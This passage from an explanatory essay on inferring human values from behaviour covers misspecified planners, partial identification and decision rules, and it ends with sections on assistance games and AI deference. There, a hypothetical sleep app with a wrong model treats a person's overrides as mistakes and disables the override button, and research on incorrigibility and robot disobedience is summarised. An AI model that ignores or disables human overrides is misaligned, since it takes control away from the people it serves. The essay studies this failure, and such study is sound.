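where c measures how strongly the assumption holds and the divergence measures how differently the two planners behave in the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Hong and colleagues admit that the assumption fails in some ordinary problems, and give a simple navigation task as an example.

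They also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. For a wrong discount factor it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − assumed factor)(1 − true factor)).

In the sleep example, where the assumed discount factor is 0.9 and the true one is 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 1.151 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.5), or about 37. The actual divergence is less than 0.003. The bound shows that the divergence goes to zero as the error does, but it is far too loose for an analyst to use in judging how accurate a discount factor has to be.

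The experiments give a better idea of the size of the error. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal with a larger reward, which the method had to infer. They slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In a second set, simulated pilots of a lunar lander misjudged the power of its engines or were still learning to fly, and the method had to infer where they wanted to land. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the difference between the assumed and actual behaviour.

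Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the lander game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred landing site fell. This is encouraging, but each step moved the planner towards a model already trained on the players. Someone who tries to improve a planner without such a model may fix one bias and leave another that used to offset it.

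Skalse and Abate also object that the analysis assumes the data identify a single reward function, which is seldom true. They add that it measures error by the ordinary distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, as with the two people who hardly care.

### When noisy rationality is worse than a guess

*Human irrationality* reports less reassuring averages. The researchers simulated people by changing one part of the equations for perfect planning at a time. Some simulated people saw only a few steps ahead, some were optimists, some overestimated their control over chance, and some felt losses more than gains. The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. The researchers applied Bayes's rule exactly, so any error came from the planner rather than an imperfect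 algorithm.

Inference that assumed noisy rationality often did worse than no inference at all when people had one of the other biases. The analyst starts by giving the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64. With the wrong planner, the data can push that probability well below 1 in 64 and make the analyst confident in a false reward function. In one grid world, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

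An approximate description of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. When people were short-sighted, it helped to assume even the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as assuming that they discounted the future steeply when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the reverse.

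Biased behaviour can also reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour if the bias is modelled correctly, as the optimist's risk-taking did. One test simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the inference did about as well as if it had given the true reward function a probability of 50%. This fell to 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 25% for those who planned seven. The drivers who planned furthest ahead all merged in the same way whatever their reward function, while those who planned less far ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, revealing that preference. In the random environments, every bias except the one about gains and losses was more informative than perfect planning at some strength. But using this extra information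 requires a precise model of the bias. The people in these tests were also simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true rewards.

### Options the person never had

A planner also includes a list of the options the person is choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

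The same thing can happen in the sleep example. Suppose a crying baby keeps the person up on 10% of tired evenings, so half of their late nights when tired are forced, and the analyst doesn't know this. The rewards for staying up that fit the remaining choices are 0.397 when rested and −1.682 when tired. The person therefore enjoys staying up when rested, and dislikes it when tired, more than the analyst thinks.

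Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they had considered, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming they had considered a different set. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, because the robot usually chose an equally good route, but the average loss differed greatly between types.

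| Best route | Relation between the two sets | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets include it | Each contains routes the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Only the robot's set includes it | The robot's set contains all of the person's | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| Only the robot's set includes it | Each contains routes the other lacks | 2.059 | 24.73 |

In the last row, the route the person demonstrates may be the worst in the robot's set. The person might choose a long route through lava because the only alternative they considered has even more lava. If the robot's set lacks that alternative but includes several short, safe routes, the robot infers that the person likes long journeys and lava.

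Some errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero, because swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. They suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, to make the disastrous case less likely. This makes the peanut mistake more likely, but that mistake caused much smaller losses in their tests.

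Random sets are not a realistic model of what people overlook, so Freedman and colleagues also tested one plausible bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's model of the person also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. With that one extra route, the robot's loss was 0.666.

### Why the theorems and the experiments differ

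The theorems address whether a wrong assumption could cause errors, while the experiments measure the errors it usually causes. An assumed discount factor of 0.51 did harm only because the rewards were extreme, as in the example of the pill that works on one night in a hundred. Hong and colleagues left only a few reward parameters unknown and assumed that the data identified them, so their tests allowed few such rewards.

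Skalse and Abate examined how much it helps to restrict the possible reward functions when an assumption is wrong. Knowing that the true reward function is a reasonable one doesn't help by itself, because with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, every reward function has a counterpart that is badly wrong. Biasing the method toward certain reward functions doesn't help much by itself either. But if both the true and the inferred reward functions belong to a restricted class, the theorems may no longer apply. For instance, requiring that rewards don't depend on the next state rules out redistribution, and an anchor action, whose reward is fixed in advance, rules out shaping. These restrictions only help if they are true of the person being studied. If going to bed is more pleasant when tired, an analyst who fixes the reward for sleeping at 0 gets a stable but wrong answer.

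The experiments also differ in how large the errors were. Hong and colleagues started with a correct planner, made it gradually worse, and found that small errors did little damage. *Human irrationality* applied the standard planner to people with substantial biases and found that this could do worse than a guess. The results are compatible, but they make it important to know how far real people are from the standard planner, which neither simulations nor a fitted model's accuracy can show.

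### How to test an inference for sensitivity

An analyst with a particular decision to make should test the errors that matter for it, since theorems cover every possible error and experiments cover the ones researchers thought of. The first step is to write down the decision. Suppose an app has to decide whether to recommend late nights to the person once they start taking the pill. They will then always be rested, so late nights are worth recommending if the reward for staying up when rested is above 0.

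The second step is to list the assumptions and choose a plausible range for each, using evidence other than the behaviour already in the model. The analyst then changes one assumption at a time and infers the rewards again, so that every version still reproduces 50% and 20%.

| Assumption changed | Staying up when rested | Staying up when tired | Evenings up with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | −1.151 | 56% |
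| The discount factor is 0.9 | 0.423 | −0.963 | 60% |
| The noise level is 2 | 0.470 | −2.302 | 56% |
| The person thinks late nights tire them only half the time | 0.118 | −1.269 | 53% |
| Half of the late nights when tired were forced | 0.397 | −1.682 | 60% |
| The variation is error | 0 | −1.386 | 50% |
| Going to bed is worth 1 more when tired than when rested | −0.265 | −0.651 | 43% |

A table like this can miss errors in the method itself, so the third step is a simulation. The analyst simulates people with known rewards and each of the suspected biases, generates as much data as the real study has, and runs the usual method on it. The analyst should then compare the results with those from keeping the prior, because assuming noisy rationality did worse than that in *Human irrationality*.

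The fourth step is to change several assumptions together and look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Let q be the chance that the person thinks a late night will tire them, and let Φ be the extra pleasure of going to bed when tired. Under soft choice with a noise level of 1, the reward for staying up when rested is

γ × q × (0.470 − Φ).

The discount factor and the person's beliefs affect the size of this reward but never its sign, so the recommendation is wrong whenever Φ is above 0.470. That is a small difference, since someone choosing between two pleasures that far apart would pick the better one only 62% of the time. If the variation in the person's behaviour is error, any extra pleasure reverses the recommendation. The analyst should therefore spend the next month finding out how much more pleasant bed is when the person is tired, rather than estimating the discount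 factor.

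## Acting when values are only partly identified

An analyst may never learn how much more pleasant going to bed is when the person is tired, but the app still has to advise that person once they start taking the pill. Picking one of the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour and treating it as the truth would hide this uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski, who has studied partial identification since the 1980s, recommends reporting the whole range of answers that fit and taking that range into account when making the decision.

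### Bounds first, assumptions second

Suppose a survey asks people whether they want an app to remind them to go to bed. Out of every 100 people, 60 say yes, 20 say no and 20 don't answer. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, between 60% and 80% of those surveyed want reminders. If we assume that they resemble the people who did answer, the figure is 75%. That assumption could be wrong, because people who ignore surveys may also dislike reminders.

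Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with the range of conclusions that weak assumptions support, then showing how far each stronger assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusions less credible, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. People who disagree about the strong assumptions can still agree on the wide range.

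We can do the same for the pill. Φ is again the extra pleasure of going to bed when tired. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption added | Φ | Evenings up with the pill | Are late nights worth recommending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft choice, accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.5 | Anything | Between 0% and 100% | Unknown |
| Going to bed is at least as pleasant when tired as when rested | 0 or more | At most 56% | Unknown |
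| A late night is no more pleasant when tired than when rested | 0 to 1.386 | 39% to 56% | Unknown |
| The person would rather be rested than tired | 0 to 0.470 | 50% to 56% | Yes, or at worst harmless |
| Going to bed is equally pleasant in both states | 0 | 56% | Yes |

The assumption in the fourth row settles the advice. As we saw, a late night when rested is as good as being tired the next day is bad. So if being tired is bad, the late night must be good, and the pill removes the harm. Many people who would reject the usual anchor assumption, in the last row, would accept the one in the fourth.

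Even the first row depends on an assumption about the planner. Without one, every reward function fits the behaviour, so we can't report a useful range as we could in the survey when we assumed nothing about the missing answers.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes such ranges for larger problems by searching for the highest and lowest answers that any payoffs fitting the observed behaviour can give. In its worked example, a firm decides each period whether to be in a market, and a subsidy cuts the cost of entering by 20%. Under the payoffs used to generate the example, the subsidy lowers the long-run chance that the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because a firm that can re-enter cheaply is also quicker to leave.

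An analyst who saw only the firm's behaviour could start by assuming that its costs aren't negative, that its profits before fixed costs are known, and that staying out earns nothing. The change is then between −12.35 points and 0. Suppose the analyst also assumes that profits rise with demand, and that entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying forever. The range narrows to between −12.35 and −3.41, so the subsidy must reduce activity. A further assumption, that what the firm gets for its equipment when it leaves doesn't depend on demand, greatly shrinks the set of payoffs that fit the behaviour but moves the upper end of the range only to −4.21. How far an assumption narrows the payoffs can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps with the decision.

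Economists usually get a single answer by assuming that a firm receives nothing when it leaves the market. In this example, the data and the first two sets of assumptions rule out that assumption.

Many researchers object that a wide range is of little use to anyone who has to act. Manski replies that the width shows how much the data and credible assumptions leave uncertain, and that deriving an exact figure from assumptions nobody can defend doesn't reduce that uncertainty. He also sees no reason why choosing the simplest hypothesis should lead to good decisions.

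### Questions that behaviour does answer

Some questions have a single answer even though more than one reward function fits the person's behaviour. Suppose an employer pays the person a bonus worth 0.5 on their reward scale for each evening they go to bed, whether rested or tired. We can predict their response from the observed 50% and 20% without choosing among those reward functions.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of each action's observed probability, which makes both states worth 0, as a stand-in for its unknown reward. With the bonus, the stand-in rewards for sleeping are −0.193 when rested and 0.277 when tired, and those for staying up remain −0.693 and −1.609. The new values of the two states satisfy

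W(rested) = ln(e^(−0.193 + 0.5W(rested)) + e^(−0.693 + 0.5W(tired)))

W(tired) = ln(e^(0.277 + 0.5W(rested)) + e^(−1.609 + 0.5W(tired))).

The solution is W(rested) = 0.609 and W(tired) = 0.731. The log odds of staying up are then

rested: −0.693 + 0.193 + 0.5 × (0.731 − 0.609) = −0.439

tired: −1.609 − 0.277 + 0.5 × (0.731 − 0.609) = −1.825.

The person will therefore stay up on 39% of rested evenings and 14% of tired ones. Other reward functions that fit give the same figures.

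| Reward function | Up when rested, with the bonus | Up when tired, with the bonus | Gain from the bonus, starting rested | Up when rested, with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 14% | 0.609 | 56% |
| Shaped with Φ(tired) = 2 | 39% | 14% | 0.609 | 32% |
| Both states worth 0 | 39% | 14% | 0.609 | 50% |

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) proves that behaviour identifies how a person would respond if any known amount were added to their rewards, and how much they would gain or lose as a result.

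They explain this by comparing the total reward from always taking one action with the total from always taking another. Under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, the total from staying up every night is lower than the total from sleeping every night, by 0.916 for someone who starts rested and by 2.303 for someone who starts tired. The bonus adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1, to the total from sleeping every night, so the differences become 1.916 and 3.303, which determine the new behaviour.

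Without the pill, someone who stays up every night is rested on the first night and tired on the rest. With the pill, they are rested every night. To value staying up every night with the pill, we have to know how much of the −0.916 came from the first night. The first night contributes 0.235 and the rest −1.151 under the original rewards, but −0.765 and −0.151 under the shaped rewards.

The analyst also has to know the size of the change in payoffs beforehand. Suppose a better television doubles the reward for staying up when rested. This makes late nights more attractive under the original rewards but less attractive under the shaped rewards, where that reward is negative. The 2021 paper proves that behaviour identifies the effect of such proportional changes only under restrictive conditions.

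A study of American farmland in the same paper shows that this matters in practice. Landowners choose whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model assumed that some of the switching costs were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land resale prices, which allowed them to test that assumption, and they rejected it. The old and new models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

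Rawat and Rust observe that economists infer rewards mainly to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers do so mainly to train agents. An agent that learns from people's behaviour and then acts in new surroundings, or with abilities people lack, is closer to the pill example than to the bonus example.

### Choosing within the range

When the range includes answers that favour different actions, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose two reward functions fit a person's behaviour equally well, and a machine can take action A, take action B, or ask the person which they want. Asking subtracts 3 from the reward, for the time and annoyance, but the machine then takes the better action.

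| Action | Payoff under the first reward function | Payoff under the second | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) compares three rules. The first gives each possibility a probability and picks the action with the highest average payoff. If the first reward function has probability p, action A is worth 10p on average, so the machine should ask unless it gives one of the two reward functions a probability above 70%. The second rule, *maximin*, picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. The third, *minimax regret*, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best payoff available under the same reward function. Under either of the last two rules, the machine should ask.

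Manski prefers minimax regret when nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities, because an action with a small maximum regret is nearly as good as the best one whichever possibility is true. Here the probabilities would have to come entirely from the prior, because both reward functions fit the behaviour equally well.

Maximin can be far more cautious than minimax regret. Suppose there are only two actions, one worth either 10 or 0 and the other worth 1 in both cases. Maximin chooses the second, giving up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1, whereas minimax regret chooses the first.

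Maximin also depends on the constant added to each reward function, which behaviour can't reveal. If we subtract 10 from every payoff under the first reward function, as potential shaping might, the person's behaviour and all the regrets stay the same. But the worst payoffs become 0 for A, −10 for B and −3 for asking, so maximin now chooses A.

Regrets and averages have a similar weakness, because they depend on the relative scale of the two reward functions. If we multiply the second function by 10, the worst regrets become 100 for A, 10 for B and 30 for asking, so B is the minimax-regret choice. As in the case of several raters, we can't infer this scale from behaviour unless we assume a noise level.

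Oddly, minimax regret can switch between two options when a third is added, even if it doesn't choose the third. Suppose option X scores 5 under one candidate reward function and 2 under another, while option Y scores 2 and 4. The worst regret is 2 for X and 3 for Y, so the rule picks X. If we add an option that scores 0 and 8, the worst regrets become 6 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for the new option, so the rule picks Y.

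If an app can't ask but has many similar users, it can hedge by recommending A to half of them and B to the other half. The average regret is then 5 whichever reward function is true, whereas recommending one option to everyone risks a regret of 10. Manski recommends this kind of diversification for public policies such as medical treatments. It works less well for one person making one choice. No rule can do well under both a reward function and its negation, as in the mirror person example.

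### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function by hand also leaves some things undetermined. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β × T),

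where T is the true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written one, and β measures how careful the designer is.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer trains a robot to cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Training contained no lava, so the written reward would have worked equally well there whatever the designer thinks of lava, and the robot's probabilities for lava's reward stay at their prior values. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava gains 4 units of reward before counting the lava itself, and the robot considers lava equally likely to have a reward of 0 or −10. The shortcut then changes the total reward by 4 − 5 = −1 on average, so the robot goes round. A robot that followed the written reward literally would count lava as 0 and take the shortcut.

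This approach makes the robot cautious in new situations, but only if it recognises that they are new. If its sensors classify lava as dirt, it will cross the lava. It may also avoid new things that are harmless, such as a carpet.

### Deferring to a person

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Besides watching the person, the machine can ask questions, wait, or let the person overrule it, and the person can act in ways that teach the machine.

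Suppose the sleep app can lock the person's phone at eleven. The lock is worth 6 if the person wants an early night and −10 if they don't, and the app assigns a 70% probability to their wanting one. Locking the phone is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the app proposes the lock and the person accepts only when they want an early night, the average value is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. In general, if U is the unknown value of acting, deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U], the value of acting without asking, or 0, the value of doing nothing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses this argument to show why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off.

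The advantage depends on the machine's uncertainty and the person's reliability. If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, proposing the lock is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.76, which is still better than imposing it. But if the app becomes 99% sure that the person wants an early night, imposing the lock is worth 5.84 and proposing it only 4.73, so an app that maximises expected reward will stop asking.

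### When deference fails

That would be fine if the app were right. Suppose instead that the person overrides the lock on 6 nights out of 20, each time because a friend in trouble has phoned. The app's model leaves out phone calls. It allows only for someone who wants early nights but overrides the lock by mistake 30% of the time, and someone who wants late nights and overrides it 70% of the time. If the app starts from even odds, after 20 nights it favours the first possibility by (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, and more nights like these would make it more confident. It therefore treats every override as a mistake and disables the button.

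Ryan Carey (2018) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, giving examples in which errors in the set of reward functions a machine considers remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers what a person wants from the person's orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, it can do better than a robot that always obeys. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often. Adding irrelevant things to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest including too much rather than too little.

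A richer model would help the app, since it would only have to account for the phone calls. But the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann applies to a model that allows for every possibility. Such a model would include the mirror person, who overrides the lock precisely when they shouldn't, and no number of overrides would rule that person out. Deference is useful only if people are more likely to stop a machine when it is doing harm than when it is helping, which is a reasonable but normative assumption. The designer therefore has to make the model broad enough to include the truth and narrow enough for the machine to learn something.

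A machine could also check whether any of its candidate explanations fits well, and defer when none does. Milli and colleagues explore ways to detect a wrong model. Such a check would help if the person had overridden the lock every Sunday and on no other day, but not when a wrong explanation fits the behaviour. Here, an override rate of 30% is exactly what the app's model predicts for someone who makes mistakes.

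Carey suggests making shutdown depend on one small component that engineers can verify, instead of on the whole model of human values. The person could then always unlock the phone, whatever the app had inferred. The drawback is that the machine will also obey mistaken orders. How much that matters depends on how far the designer trusts the model, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to how far it should be trusted.

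### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think these difficulties come from making preferences the target of alignment. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by values, and that people often can't rank options that serve different values. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. We judge human professionals in much the same way, expecting an accountant to keep honest books without needing to know everything a client wants from life.

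Following rules and standards that people set themselves avoids several identification problems. A rule such as "lock my phone at eleven unless I enter the code" specifies a policy directly, so nobody has to infer a reward function, separate the person's values from their mistakes, or put different people's rewards on a common scale. And if people create a standard by agreeing on it, their agreement partly settles what the standard is, whereas an analyst can be wrong about a person's hidden reward function. Agreement doesn't make a standard good, however, and someone still has to decide who takes part.

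Narrow goals have similar advantages. An app that learns only when someone likes to receive reminders can rely on a crude model of that person's errors, and its small mistakes will be easy to correct. It will also mostly face conditions like those it learned from, where the remaining ambiguity about rewards does little harm. But it can't be expected to do much better than the person in unfamiliar conditions.

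Giving priority to what people say is a normative assumption, as we saw in the case of regret, and it can fail. The discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a proposal to learn people's goals from what they say about how they want their lives to go. But people may say they want no outside influence on their values when they would be better off hearing an AI system's arguments about those values.

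Instructions also need interpretation. If the person tells the app, "Help me get to bed earlier", it could send a reminder, lock the phone or cancel their sister's birthday party. To choose among these, the app needs a forward map from what people want to what they say, which accounts for what they took for granted and which situations they had in mind. Many different wishes would produce the same sentence. Roles leave similar gaps. For example, "act as a good assistant" doesn't specify what to do when the person's request at noon conflicts with their request at eleven.

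Suppose the person gives that instruction and then starts taking the pill. The app should stop reminding them if they wanted early nights only to avoid being tired, but carry on if they like early nights for their own sake. The instruction fits both wishes, just as their behaviour before the pill fitted both the original rewards and the shaped ones. But the app can ask which they meant, and the person can change the instruction.
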